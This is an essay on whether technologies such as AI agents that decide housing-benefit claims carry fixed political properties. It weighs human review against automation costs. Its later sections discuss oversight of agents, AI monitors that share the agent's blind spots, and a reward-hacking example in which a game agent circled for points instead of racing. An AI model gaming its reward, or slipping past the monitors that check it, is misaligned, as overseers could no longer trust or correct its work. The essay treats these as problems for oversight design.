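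These cases are a reason to be suspicious when people with money at stake say what a machine requires. But the factory law showed only that mills could run without children. It did not disprove Engels's claim that everyone in a mill must keep the same hours, and the more intensive work that followed probably made timekeeping stricter. Feenberg says only that better designs can "usually" be found, and he admits that new demands on a technology can reduce efficiency until someone finds such a design. He also criticizes the philosopher Martin Heidegger for thinking so abstractly that he could not tell electricity from atom bombs. That criticism makes sense only if some technologies are harder to reform than others.

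### Winner's reply of 1993

Winner answered the sociologists in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). A black box here is a device that people use without asking how it got its design. Social constructivists such as Pinch and Bijker open the box by showing which groups argued over the design and how one side won. Winner granted that their histories were detailed but criticized what they left out.

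They explained where technologies came from but said almost nothing about how those technologies affected people. They also studied the social groups that had a say in a design, so they tended to miss people who had none. A history of the tomato harvester written this way could cover engineers, plant breeders and growers in detail and barely mention the pickers. Winner also thought the method overlooked deeper causes, such as an economic system that gives some groups influence before any argument over a design begins. He objected, too, that its practitioners avoided taking moral or political positions, so they showed how things might have been different without saying how they ought to be.

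Constructivists answered some of these objections. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* describes how Bijker responded to the complaint about deeper causes with the idea of a *technological frame*, roughly the shared goals, theories and habits that shape how a group approaches an artifact. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* answers the charge of indifference by noting that Bijker and others were already turning to practical problems. Philosophers disagreed about constructivism too. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, contrasts Winner, who criticized it, with Feenberg, who built on it.

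Winner's complaints are mostly fair, and the one about missing groups is particularly important for AI agents, since benefits claimants rarely take part in purchasing decisions. But the complaints do not show that any technology has fixed properties. A historian could write at length about the pickers, condemn what happened to them, and still find that someone could have built the harvester differently. To settle whether a property is fixed, we need a way to check claims of practical necessity one at a time.

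### A test for fixed properties

Winner never gives a procedure for deciding what a technology requires in practice, but we can reconstruct one from the definition of a fixed property. The answer depends on which purpose, set of available designs, and cost limit we choose.

In symbols, let *D* be the set of available designs, *P* the purpose and *c* the cost limit. The designs that qualify are

*F* = {*d* in *D* : *d* serves *P*, and cost(*d*) ≤ *c*}

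and a property is fixed, relative to these choices, if *F* contains at least one design and every design in *F* has the property. The requirement of at least one design rules out a trick. If nothing on the market can do the job at the price, then "every design that qualifies requires a police state" is true in the empty sense in which all unicorns are bald. The right conclusion in that case is that nobody can do the job yet.

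Cost here includes delay, risk and trouble as well as money. A design is available if people could put it to use by the time they need it. It doesn't have to be on sale already, but a rough sketch isn't enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits office's agent costs $2 per claim, that having a caseworker weigh a claim properly costs $30, and that 30% of claims are refused. The property in question is that people lose housing support without any official weighing their case.

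| Design | Average cost per claim | Does an official weigh every refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides everything | $2 | No |
| The agent grants claims, and a caseworker weighs each proposed refusal | $2 + 0.3 × $30 = $11 | Yes |
| A caseworker weighs every claim that the agent prepares | $2 + $30 = $32 | Yes |

If the office can spend $5 per claim, only the top design qualifies, so the property is fixed. At $15 the middle design also qualifies, so the property is no longer fixed, even though the agent is the same. A vendor who says that automation "necessarily" removes officials from refusals might therefore be right only because of the office's budget.

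The claim that a property is fixed can be refuted by a single design without it, but no number of designs with it can prove the claim, because the next one might be different. Chandler's evidence about railway hierarchies had this problem. A convincing claim therefore needs a mechanism that explains why a design without the property would fail, such as two trains meeting on a single track, and not just the observation that every successful company does it the same way.

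### How to defeat a claim of fixity

The most direct way to show that a property isn't fixed is to produce a counterexample, a design that does the job within the limit and lacks the property. When pedals turned the wheel directly, a fast bicycle needed a big front wheel, which was a practical necessity in the full sense. Then manufacturers added a chain. If the chain turns a 28-inch wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, the bicycle travels 2 × π × 28 inches, or 14.7 feet, the same as the Rudge Ordinary. The big wheel was fixed only relative to the designs of the 1870s. Claims that a property of AI agents is fixed also need a date, probably including the month, because agents are changing so fast.

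Another way is to accept a higher cost. The shipowners may well have been right that safe boilers were too expensive at the fares they wanted to charge. Congress in effect raised the acceptable cost for every firm at once. This is easier for a legislature than for a single firm, whose rivals might keep the cheap boilers.

People can also ask the technology to do less, as with Winner's ship at the dock. Many properties that are fixed for an agent that decides claims would disappear if the office used it only to find missing documents. Conversely, when managers ask a system to do more or work faster, fewer designs can meet the requirements, and an optional property can become fixed without anyone changing the technology.

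Finally, a different layer of the system may be easier to change than the one under discussion. Suppose that nobody could have raised the bridges on Long Island. New York could still have built the railway branch to Jones Beach, which would have let people without cars reach the beach. For an AI agent, the layers are alignment training, system design, and the laws and appeal procedures around both. Anyone who calls a property of agents fixed should therefore say which layers they have allowed to vary. Researchers who can only change the training may think a property is unavoidable when an administrator could change it by requiring an extra approval.

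All these moves let more designs qualify, which makes it less likely that every qualifying design shares a given property. The sociologists' objections are right insofar as they do the same. Pinch and Bijker add forgotten designs, Feenberg questions the cost limit, Woolgar and Cooper question who gets to describe the purpose, and Joerges points to the layer of rules and rights. None of these objections shows in advance that a counterexample exists for a particular property, so someone has to look for one.

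### Four grades of claim

"Fixed or not" is still rather crude, and it helps to sort claims about what a technology brings with it into four grades.

A property is *constitutive* if it is part of what the thing is for. The ability to destroy a city is constitutive of an atom bomb, because a bomb without it would be a failed bomb. Neither design nor money can remove a constitutive property, so people can avoid it only by wanting something else.

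A property is *practically necessary* if it passes the test but is not part of the purpose. For example, a bomb needs a chain of command because the alternatives are intolerable, but nobody builds a bomb for the sake of the chain of command.

A property is *favored by competition* if workable designs without it exist, but those who use them tend to lose customers, money or wars to those who don't. Winner's phrase "strongly compatible" covers many such cases but doesn't identify what favors the property. Competition can make such a property a practical necessity for a particular firm, because it lowers the cost the firm can tolerate. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that military and economic rivalry affects whole societies in this way. The property is still not truly necessary, because an agreement or a law binding all the competitors could remove it, as the boiler law did.

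A property is *contingent* if designs with and without it do about equally well, and the builders' habits, prejudices or interests explain which design people got. The height of an overpass is contingent, and so is the height of a step at the door of a public building. Contingent properties can still do as much harm as necessary ones. Such a step can keep people out for a century.

### The ship, the bomb, solar power and the harvester

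Engels's ship example supports a more limited claim than he supposed. The ship's purpose is to cross the sea and survive storms, and the property it supposedly requires is one captain whom everybody obeys. The proposed mechanism is that a ship can sink in less time than a crew needs to debate. But the economist Peter Leeson has described how pirate crews in the early eighteenth century elected their captains, could vote them out, and gave them unquestioned command only in a fight or a chase. Their ships still sailed well. So obedience in an emergency looks practically necessary, but a captain whom the owners appoint and who also rules the crew in calm weather does not. Shipowners may have had good commercial reasons to want such a captain, but those reasons concern profit and control rather than what a ship needs to cross the sea.

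It is hard to make any of the four moves work for the bomb. No known design is safe to leave unguarded. Almost nobody would accept a higher risk that a thief or a rogue officer destroys a city. A country can narrow the purpose, for instance by storing its warheads apart from its missiles so that it can retaliate only after a delay, but it still has to guard the warheads. Additional layers, such as coded locks, tighten control. Strict, centralized control of the weapons is about as clear a case of practical necessity as there is.

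The test still narrows Winner's claim a little. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. A law requiring a second official to agree before a *first* strike would leave the weapons just as deadly and just as well guarded, and an enemy would still have to fear retaliation. Control of the bomb must be limited to very few people, but not to one. A country with the bomb can also decide how to choose those people and what they must disclose afterward.

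Solar power fails the test. Its advocates in the 1970s thought it suited local, democratic control, but companies have since covered deserts with panels and sold the electricity through the ordinary grid, so solar power does not require local control. It may not even favor local control, because large solar farms usually produce electricity more cheaply than rooftop panels, and price competition pushes toward bigger plants. Still, a town can own a solar farm and a distant corporation can own the panels on someone's roof, so control depends mostly on ownership and on the rules for selling to the grid, as Winner more or less predicted.

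The harvester was hard to classify because nobody knows whether engineers could have built a small, cheap one. With the test, we can ask instead whether small growers could have used the big one. The machine cost about $50,000 and saved around $6 a ton. If that saving does not already account for the machine's price, a grower had to harvest about 8,300 tons to recover its cost. A grower who produced 400 tons a year would have needed 21 seasons, while ten such growers who bought a machine together would have needed just over two.

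To share a machine, growers would have had to plant at different times so that their tomatoes did not all ripen in the same week, and the last in line would have risked rain. But wheat farmers have long hired traveling crews who bring their own combines, so sharing is plausible. Winner's statement that the machines were compatible "only" with highly concentrated growing is therefore probably too strong. It seems more likely that competition favored concentration, given what the machine cost, who could borrow money, and a public university that was not working for small growers. A loan program for cooperatives might have kept many more than 600 growers in business.

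Ten small growers sharing a harvester would have sent their picking crews home just as one large grower did, because the machine's purpose was to bring in tomatoes with fewer people. The loss of picking work is therefore constitutive.

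## Claims that AI as a whole has a fixed politics

Several writers have recently argued that AI has a fixed politics, regardless of which system people buy or how they set it up. If they are right, the benefits office only has to decide whether to use AI at all, and can stop comparing products and debating approval steps.

### The argument that AI destroys institutions

In the most widely read argument of this kind, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions." They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and expectations of a field such as law, medicine or education, not the courts, hospitals and schools that put them into practice. Agents are a small part of what they call "AI", which includes language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and software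 that makes decisions automatically, such as content moderation.

Hartzog and Silbey base their argument on affordances, the uses that a thing's design encourages. They think that AI encourages people to hand over their work, much as a coffee mug encourages them to lift it to their mouths, and that people who are short of time or money will do so. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarizes their view as being that AI mostly does this damage while working as intended.

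The argument has four steps:

1. An institution survives only if it can adapt and if people regard it as legitimate.
2. For this it needs expertise that passes from person to person, decisions that people can question, and relationships among the people involved.
3. AI systems, used as designed, erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people.
4. So the more an institution uses AI, the less it can adapt and the less legitimate it becomes, until it fails.

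Most of the dispute concerns the third step, which makes three separate claims.

On expertise, Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution is worse off whether the AI is right or wrong. If its output looks good enough, managers replace people with it, and employees no longer pass on what they know to their successors. If the output is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. As evidence they cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI, and press reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, invented studies. Self-reported effort is weak evidence that a profession has lost its skills. Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces an original idea, a claim that looks weaker now that models produce new mathematics.

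Hartzog and Silbey use "short-circuiting decisions" to mean removing the points at which people inside an institution would stop to reflect or object. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up. The rule behind the rejection is in the software, where neither patients nor staff can argue with it. Hartzog and Silbey also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error. They doubt that a machine with nothing to lose would ever defy its superiors like this.

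In their most serious real case, an automated system in the Netherlands falsely accused about 30,000 parents on welfare of fraud and left them without recourse. This is good evidence that automated decisions can do enormous harm, but weaker evidence that they must do so, because the Dutch state could have given the parents a working appeal without changing the algorithm.

The evidence on isolation is the weakest. One survey asked employees about colleagues who had sent them "workslop," meaning AI output that creates more work than it saves. Of those who received it, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy. People probably also think less of colleagues who send them careless work done without AI. In another survey, half of students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Hartzog and Silbey rely heavily on *Bowling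 Alone*, the political scientist Robert Putnam's history of how Americans withdrew from community life, but Putnam dates the start of that decline to the 1960s, long before AI chatbots were widely used.

### What "current" leaves open

Hartzog and Silbey write that the "current design" of AI systems degrades institutions, and they kept the word "current" when they revised the abstract in June 2026. Taken literally, this claim is about the products of the mid-2020s, and it might not apply to better ones. But they also write that AI systems weaken institutions "by their nature" and would be a poison pill even in their best uses. A list of bad products can't establish this much stronger claim.

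The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who greatly admired the paper, read it in the narrower sense. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he hoped the paper's title would be changed to say "Generative AI" instead of "AI", because the critique concerns current approaches, not every possible approach. The new title would not quite fit either, since facial recognition cameras are not generative AI.

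Hartzog and Silbey consider an alternative proposed by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, under which a bureaucracy would use AI only if clear lines of human accountability remain, the staff who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly, and it doesn't undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey argue that people wouldn't keep to these conditions, because they weaken safeguards wherever there is money to make or a job to finish quickly. They don't argue that a system that met the conditions would break down.

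This is a plausible mechanism. A manager who drops a check saves money this year, while the loss of public trust comes later and falls on everyone. But on this account the harm comes from incentives, as the thin boiler walls on American steamboats did, and a law can change incentives. Hartzog and Silbey seem to agree, because they predict collapse only "without rules" to limit AI, and they ask for such rules. Hartzog also told Marcus that the paper began as a more hopeful one, and that he and Silbey had been too optimistic about people's willingness to protect institutions, which is a judgment about politics at least as much as about AI.

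One of their footnotes even describes a successful escape from dependence on commercial legal databases. The companies offered law schools cheap access on condition that they train students on the companies' platforms. Universities instead built free public databases and helped others do the same. Lawyers still search for cases by computer, but they no longer depend entirely on the companies.

Applying the test for fixed properties to the benefits office means looking for a design that avoids each harm and still handles claims at a tolerable cost.

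| Claim | A design that might be a counterexample | What it would cost the office |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes expertise | Caseworkers decide each claim first, and the agent checks their work | Most of the time the agent could have saved |
| AI short-circuits decisions | A caseworker weighs each proposed refusal and writes out the reasons | Staff time for every refusal |
| AI isolates people | The agent handles the files while caseworkers spend the time with claimants | The wages of caseworkers it might have let go |

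A vendor could set up any of these today without retraining the model, but it is less certain that they would work as hoped. A caseworker whom the agent has corrected thirty times may start guessing what the agent will say. Even so, anyone who claims that *every* use of AI erodes expertise has to explain why all such arrangements would fail, and the evidence so far comes mostly from places that didn't try them. Each design also gives up part of the saving that made the agent attractive, so on a low enough budget all three harms could be unavoidable.

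### Compared to what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces, he objects that they never quite say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work, but real ones often fall well short. He thinks they therefore overstate some risks and miss cases where AI might repair an institution's faults.

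One example in the response, which Paul Horwitz quotes in a review for Jotwell, concerns legal help. Flawed help from AI looks bad beside a competent lawyer, but many people can't afford a lawyer, and for them the realistic alternative is no help at all. Perlman recommends sorting AI applications carefully and managing each one's costs and benefits. (Perlman also disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had helped draft the text, which either undermines the argument or illustrates it, depending on the reader.)

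This objection exposes a gap in the test. Suppose that no available agent gives claimants a proper explanation for a refusal. The lack of explanation is then a fixed property, but if caseworkers were already sending out form letters with a box ticked, adopting the agent did not cause it. To say that a property *comes with* adoption, we have to show that every qualifying agent has it and that the office would otherwise have less of it or none.

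Perlman is a little unfair on one point. In a footnote, Hartzog and Silbey say that removing AI would not necessarily fix institutions, but that adding it will enfeeble them. So they are comparing against the same flawed institution without AI. But they lack evidence about it, because their cases describe institutions that used AI and did badly, and rarely include measurements of how those institutions did before.

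Horwitz thinks the question is somewhat beside the point, because the paper's real merit is that it treats institutions as social processes rather than as producers of outputs. He also doubts that AI started the problem, and compares it to an accelerant poured over a house that is already burning. In 2020, reporters at *The New York Times* revolted against the editor of the opinion page, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had stopped respecting institutional roles before language models could have been the cause.

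He contrasts Perlman's ordinary cost-benefit analysis with something like a precautionary principle in Hartzog and Silbey, under which a catastrophic and irreversible threat justifies acting before all the evidence is in. That would be a respectable reason to refuse AI broadly, but it would be based on uncertainty and wouldn't show that the harm is built in.

### "A fascist artifact"

The German writer Jürgen Geuter, who publishes as "tante," goes further, calling AI "a machine for the creation of epistemic injustice" in a 2026 essay quoted by OSnews. Epistemic injustice is philosophers' term for wronging people as knowers, for instance by discounting what they say about their own lives. Geuter thinks AI replaces truth with whatever a technological elite wants people to believe, so that the elite can control them, and he considers this a fascist project.

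Geuter puts AI in the same category as Winner's atom bomb, according to flyingpenguin's critical reply, *AI Is Not a Fascist Artifact*. His evidence includes Palantir's marketing of software for deciding whom to kill, the investor Marc Andreessen's demands for freedom from regulation, and image models that reproduce the racism in their training data. He generalizes from these cases to AI itself using the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does.

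The reply to this argument uses Beer's own work as a counterexample. In the early 1970s Beer designed Cybersyn, a centralized computer system for coordinating the nationalized industries of Chile under its socialist president, Salvador Allende. If a system's purpose is what it does, Cybersyn was socialist because it served a socialist government. So its politics depended on who ran it, and a different government could have used much the same computers for something else.

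flyingpenguin also objects that Geuter's evidence concerns who owns AI and how they use it, while Winner's claim about the bomb concerned what the thing needs in order to work. The counterexamples offered are Apertus, a language model that two Swiss public universities trained from scratch, and the models of the company Pleias. People can run such a model on their own computer, with no connection to the organization that made it.

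These models refute the claim that a working language model *requires* an elite that controls it, but they don't refute everything in Geuter's essay. A model from a public university can still reproduce prejudices in its training data, and an official can still believe it over a claimant. This epistemic injustice can happen without fascists, which is a reason to discuss it separately from fascism.

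The comparison with the bomb also supports both sides. The reply mentions the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that the US Army gave to three-man crews in the early 1960s, and concludes that a state can decentralize the launching of nuclear weapons but not their production. AI might be similar if anyone can run a model but only a few organizations can train the best ones.

Geuter accepts that artists and activists have turned oppressive technologies against their original purpose, though he considers this difficult. His view is closer to Winner's weaker claim of strong compatibility and easier to defend. Surveillance software probably does help a repressive government more than it helps the people it watches. But the difficulty of repurposing a technology can be great for facial recognition and slight for a program that translates letters to claimants.

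### Governments and their private partners

In *Artificial Intentions*, published in a book on Winner's legacy, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) make a narrower claim, about AI in government only. They think scholars have paid too little attention to Winner's idea of inherently political artifacts. They argue that AI's need for data, expertise and infrastructure *requires* a more horizontal form of governance, in which a government works alongside other organizations instead of simply directing them. This need, they argue, also *attracts* partnerships with private companies, and they worry that companies will gain power over public services as a result.

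This claim is much easier to test because it identifies what the technology needs. An agent that decides housing claims needs income records, people who understand the system, and computers to run it on. No design avoids these needs, so they are practically necessary. An agency that ran a published model on its own servers with its own engineers would be a counterexample to the claim that a private partner is also necessary. Models that anyone may download already exist, so the agency would mainly need money and staff.

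Most agencies would find this hard. They often pay engineers less than companies do, and an office that processes a few thousand claims a month can't spread the cost of a technical team the way a vendor with hundreds of customers can. Cost therefore gives agencies a reason to partner with private firms. An agency that managed without a partner would probably still buy its chips from a private firm, so the partnership can return at a lower layer of the technology after the agency has ended it at a higher one. Governments could reduce this cost pressure by sharing a public technical team among many offices.

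Perlman's question also applies here. Public offices bought computers, databases and consultants from private companies long before they bought AI. A company that maintains a payroll database has some power over the office, but it doesn't usually influence how the office judges an excuse for late paperwork. If AI partnerships are worse than earlier ones, it is probably because the AI company can influence such judgments, and the office can look for that influence in a contract.

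### What AI can and can't replace in a bureaucracy

Some people have drawn the opposite political conclusion from the same broad premise, and expect AI to give leaders the obedient administration they always wanted. They think part of an order is now lost at each level of a hierarchy, and that AI agents would carry out orders exactly. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi dispute this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They report asking someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AI with general human abilities would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

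Farrell and Shalizi reply that carrying out orders is only one part of what bureaucracies do. Officials at every level also have to choose between aims that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs program of the 1930s, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. A computer can maximize a score, but somebody must first decide how much of one aim is worth giving up for the other. This argument also applies to far more capable agents, because people could still reasonably disagree with the balance such an agent proposed.

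They prefer to treat AI as a *social technology*, a systematic way of organizing relations among people, like a market or a bureaucracy. All such technologies rely on simplified summaries, and what the summaries leave out affects who benefits. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could then mix good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter.

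With AI, the loss often falls on unusual cases. Developers train a statistical model to do well on average, so they accept worse results in rare cases in exchange for better results in common ones. If 2% of housing claims were unusual, to use an invented figure, the model might do worse on those claims.

| | Correct on ordinary claims | Correct on odd claims | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 50% | 98.0% |
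| Model B | 97% | 95% | 97.0% |

An office that looks only at the overall figure will choose model A, which gets half of the odd claims wrong. If the office counts a mistake on an odd claim as two and a half times as bad as an ordinary mistake, model B is the better choice. Some such trade-off may be unavoidable, but the office can choose how to weigh the mistakes.

The obvious counterexample is an agent that passes odd claims to a caseworker, but this works only if the agent can tell that a claim is odd. Farrell and Shalizi warn that models may give no sign when they face a case they can't handle. They cite a 2019 argument that a human official uses a strange case to rethink what a policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned. That argument was about an earlier generation of software, and a current agent can at least read a claimant's letter and notice that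 it is strange. Farrell and Shalizi think the basic problem remains, but they base this on how statistical models work, not on a comparison of agents and caseworkers handling real claims. Caseworkers in a hurry also miss odd cases.

Farrell and Shalizi also don't expect AI to simply favor the people at the top. If Chinese leaders use language models to assess junior officials, those officials can have their staff write documents that lead the model to rate them well. A government that represses open dissent also has less data for predicting it. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy with language models will be harder to control than critics fear and enthusiasts hope. They add that small, cheap models would lead to a less centralized economy than large models with a decisive advantage, so whether AI makes the economy more or less centralized may depend on what models cost.

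### Asking about properties instead

The more designs the word "AI" covers, the fewer properties they can all share. A facial recognition camera, a program that predicts how proteins fold and an agent that decides housing claims have little in common beyond being statistical models trained on data. Any claim that holds for all of them is likely to be as general as Farrell and Shalizi's point that every summary leaves something out, which also applies to paper forms.

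It is also too easy to refute a claim about AI as a whole without helping anyone. Apertus is a good counterexample to Geuter's claim, but it does nothing for a claimant whose office has bought a commercial agent that nobody there understands. Several OSnews readers replied to Geuter that AI is just a tool, but that is also a claim about AI as a whole, and it is no more useful to the office. The office has to decide whether an agent should sort the mail, draft letters or refuse claims, and the answer may differ for each. Hartzog and Silbey also focus on particular practices when they propose remedies, and want lawmakers to ban facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data outright.

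AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* reasonably objects to focusing on whether one AI system or application is good or bad when the same few companies continue to dominate the market. Someone who inspects agents individually could approve them all without noticing that they came from the same supplier. But a property can belong to a whole market as well as to a single product. "Three companies supply the judgment of every benefits office in the country" is a specific claim, with a mechanism to look for and possible counterexamples. An office would have to look beyond its own agent to check it.

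## Delegated judgment

When the benefits agent asks a claimant for a recent payslip, it makes a small judgment, since it could have asked the employer or accepted the wage in the payroll database. An agent makes many choices like this while handling a claim, and some affect whether a family keeps its housing support. Better training might make these choices wiser. It is less clear that training, or any other design change, could leave them all to a person and still give the office an agent worth buying.

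### Why instructions run out

When one person (the principal) has another (the agent) act for them, the agent often knows more about the job and may want something different from it, so the principal spends time and money on instructions, incentives and checks. Economists and lawyers have long studied this principal-agent problem, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies it to AI. In theory, a principal could solve it with a "complete contingent contract," which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. People also sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

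Even a simple contract has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no clause for a hurricane that wipes out the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards developers use to train AI are incomplete for much the same reasons. OpenAI once trained a program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to go around in circles hitting the targets that earned points, and never finished the race. They call such mistakes in setting rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

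The instructions people give to a finished agent have gaps too. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user hasn't specified which platform to use, which customers to approach or how to advertise, so the agent has to choose. Human agents also have to make such choices. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, for the point that an agent has to decide what to do at the time of acting even when the instructions are detailed and clear.

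A benefits office has detailed rules but still employs caseworkers to apply them. Suppose one rule excuses claimants who had "good cause" for reporting a new job late. The office can list good causes, but eventually someone will have a reason that isn't on the list.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that whenever a contract leaves a question open, someone needs the authority to decide it. The developer can influence the decision through training, but only in advance and in general terms, so training leaves gaps too. When an unusual claim arrives, either the agent or a person has to settle it.

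How well an agent fills gaps in its instructions depends largely on its training. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow, a robot earns rewards only for moving boxes across a room, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, because people fill the gaps in their contracts from law and custom. Today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing and would probably avoid the vase too. But the person also knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed, and no developer has given a model anything quite like those consequences.

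*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) separates the authority to set a goal from the authority to decide, moment by moment, how to pursue it. It argues that agents take over the second kind, and that a chief executive whose strategy an AI system carries out through thousands of unreviewed decisions keeps only nominal authority. This seems too strong, since chief executives have never reviewed all the small decisions their employees make. But a chief executive can find the employee who made a particular decision and ask why.

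### What it costs to check everything

An office could let the agent fill the gaps and have a caseworker check every choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes a caseworker 480 minutes and that an agent does it in 120 actions. If reviewing an action takes four minutes, reviewing all of them takes 480 minutes and the office saves no time. If the caseworker reviews one action in ten, which takes 48 minutes, the office saves 432 minutes but leaves 108 actions unreviewed.

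In general, if the caseworker reviews a share *f* of the actions, then

minutes saved = 480 × (1 − *f*)

unreviewed actions = 120 × (1 − *f*)

So the office saves four minutes for each action that nobody checks, and it can save more time only by leaving more actions unchecked. The last two columns of the table show how many of the unchecked actions would be bad with a mediocre model and with a much better one.

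| Share reviewed | Minutes saved | Unreviewed actions | Bad ones, if 5% are bad | Bad ones, if 0.5% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 240 | 60 | 3 | 0.3 |
| One in ten | 432 | 108 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| None | 480 | 120 | 6 | 0.6 |

Better training greatly reduces the number of bad actions, but it doesn't change who made the 108 decisions and may well lead to more unreviewed ones. A manager who can tolerate three unchecked bad actions per task needs half the actions reviewed with the mediocre model, but can stop reviewing altogether with the better one.

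These figures assume that checking a step takes as long as doing it, an average of four minutes. If a review took one minute, the caseworker could check all 120 steps in two hours, and the office would still save six hours. Some steps, such as matching two wage figures, are that quick to check. But to judge an excuse, the caseworker has to read the claimant's letters, and by then she has done most of the work herself.

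*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. Matthias argues in a footnote against requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis, because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This isn't quite right, since an expert might confirm diagnoses much faster than she could make them. Kolt similarly argues that a principal who controls any kind of agent too closely loses the benefit of delegating.

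By definition, an AI agent takes many steps without a person directing each one, so it must have some discretion. Without any, it would be an ordinary program. Some of that discretion will go unreviewed only if the office using the agent wants to save staff time and the work is slow to check. Most plans to have agents decide benefit claims probably meet both conditions. In those cases, unreviewed judgment comes with the agent for the same reason that lost picking work came with the tomato harvester, because the purpose was to do the job with less human labor. An office would avoid unreviewed judgment if it used an agent only for a second opinion on claims its caseworkers had already decided.

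This leaves open how much the agent decides and about what. People can keep that discretion small in several ways without spending all day on reviews.

### Reviewing only what matters

If only six of the 120 actions are important, a person can review just those six. This takes 24 minutes and saves 456, which is both faster and safer than the random check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that the steps people most need to catch are rare. Anthropic examined about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who had built on its Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 120 actions would contain about one irreversible action.

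Claude made these classifications, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. A reversible action can still be serious. The office can reverse a refusal after three months, but the family may have lost the apartment by then. So someone has to list the important steps, and that list will have gaps like any other instruction. If the agent judges which steps are important, it takes back some discretion.

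A more awkward problem is that the small steps influence the big one. By the time a caseworker sees a proposed refusal, the agent has chosen which records to search, decided which documents to request, and summarized the claimant's letters. If the summary leaves out that her mother was dying when she missed the deadline, the caseworker may refuse the claim in good faith. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between *formal* authority, the right to choose, and *real* authority, the capacity to get one's choice in practice. The caseworker keeps the formal authority over refusals, but her real authority depends on what she knows about the claim.

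Even so, this proposal lets the agent prepare cases and lets a person stop a refusal before it does any harm.

### A second AI, or an agent in pieces

The office could also have another AI review the 108 actions. Kolt considers this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it monitors. Suppose that 5% of the actions are bad and the monitor catches four in five. The number of bad actions that go undetected then drops from 5.4 to about 1.1, though the drop would be smaller if both systems use the same model and share its blind spots. Like better training, this reduces errors, but a person has still weighed only 12 actions. A monitor might do more for human judgment by picking the 12 most doubtful actions for the caseworker to review, instead of leaving her with a random 12.

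Engineers can also use separate programs for the things an agent needs: a goal, information about the situation, a way of making plans and the means to carry them out. In the benefits office, one program could write a plan for each claim without having access to the payments system. A caseworker would correct the plan, and a second program would carry it out. Reading a one-page plan takes far less time than reviewing 120 actions. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research center, reports a finding by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi that is consistent with this: people worked with agents most efficiently when they grouped tasks together and gave human input at the start and the end.

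A plan, like any instruction, may not cover every case. "Request a payslip and recalculate" is clear until a payslip arrives that shows two employers and a deduction nobody recognizes. If the program carrying out the plan stops to ask, the caseworker loses some of the time she saved. If it works out what to do itself, the discretion has moved to it from the planner. Splitting an agent still makes its discretion easier to find and limit, since the office can see which component made a choice and restrict that component.

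### Autonomy as a setting

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six-level scale of autonomy suggests a different objection. If whoever deploys an agent can choose its level, discretion looks like a setting rather than a property of agents. This is largely right about the *amount* of discretion. A system at the lowest level is not an agent in the sense used here, but the office can still choose among the levels above it.

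People don't always leave the setting where they found it. Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

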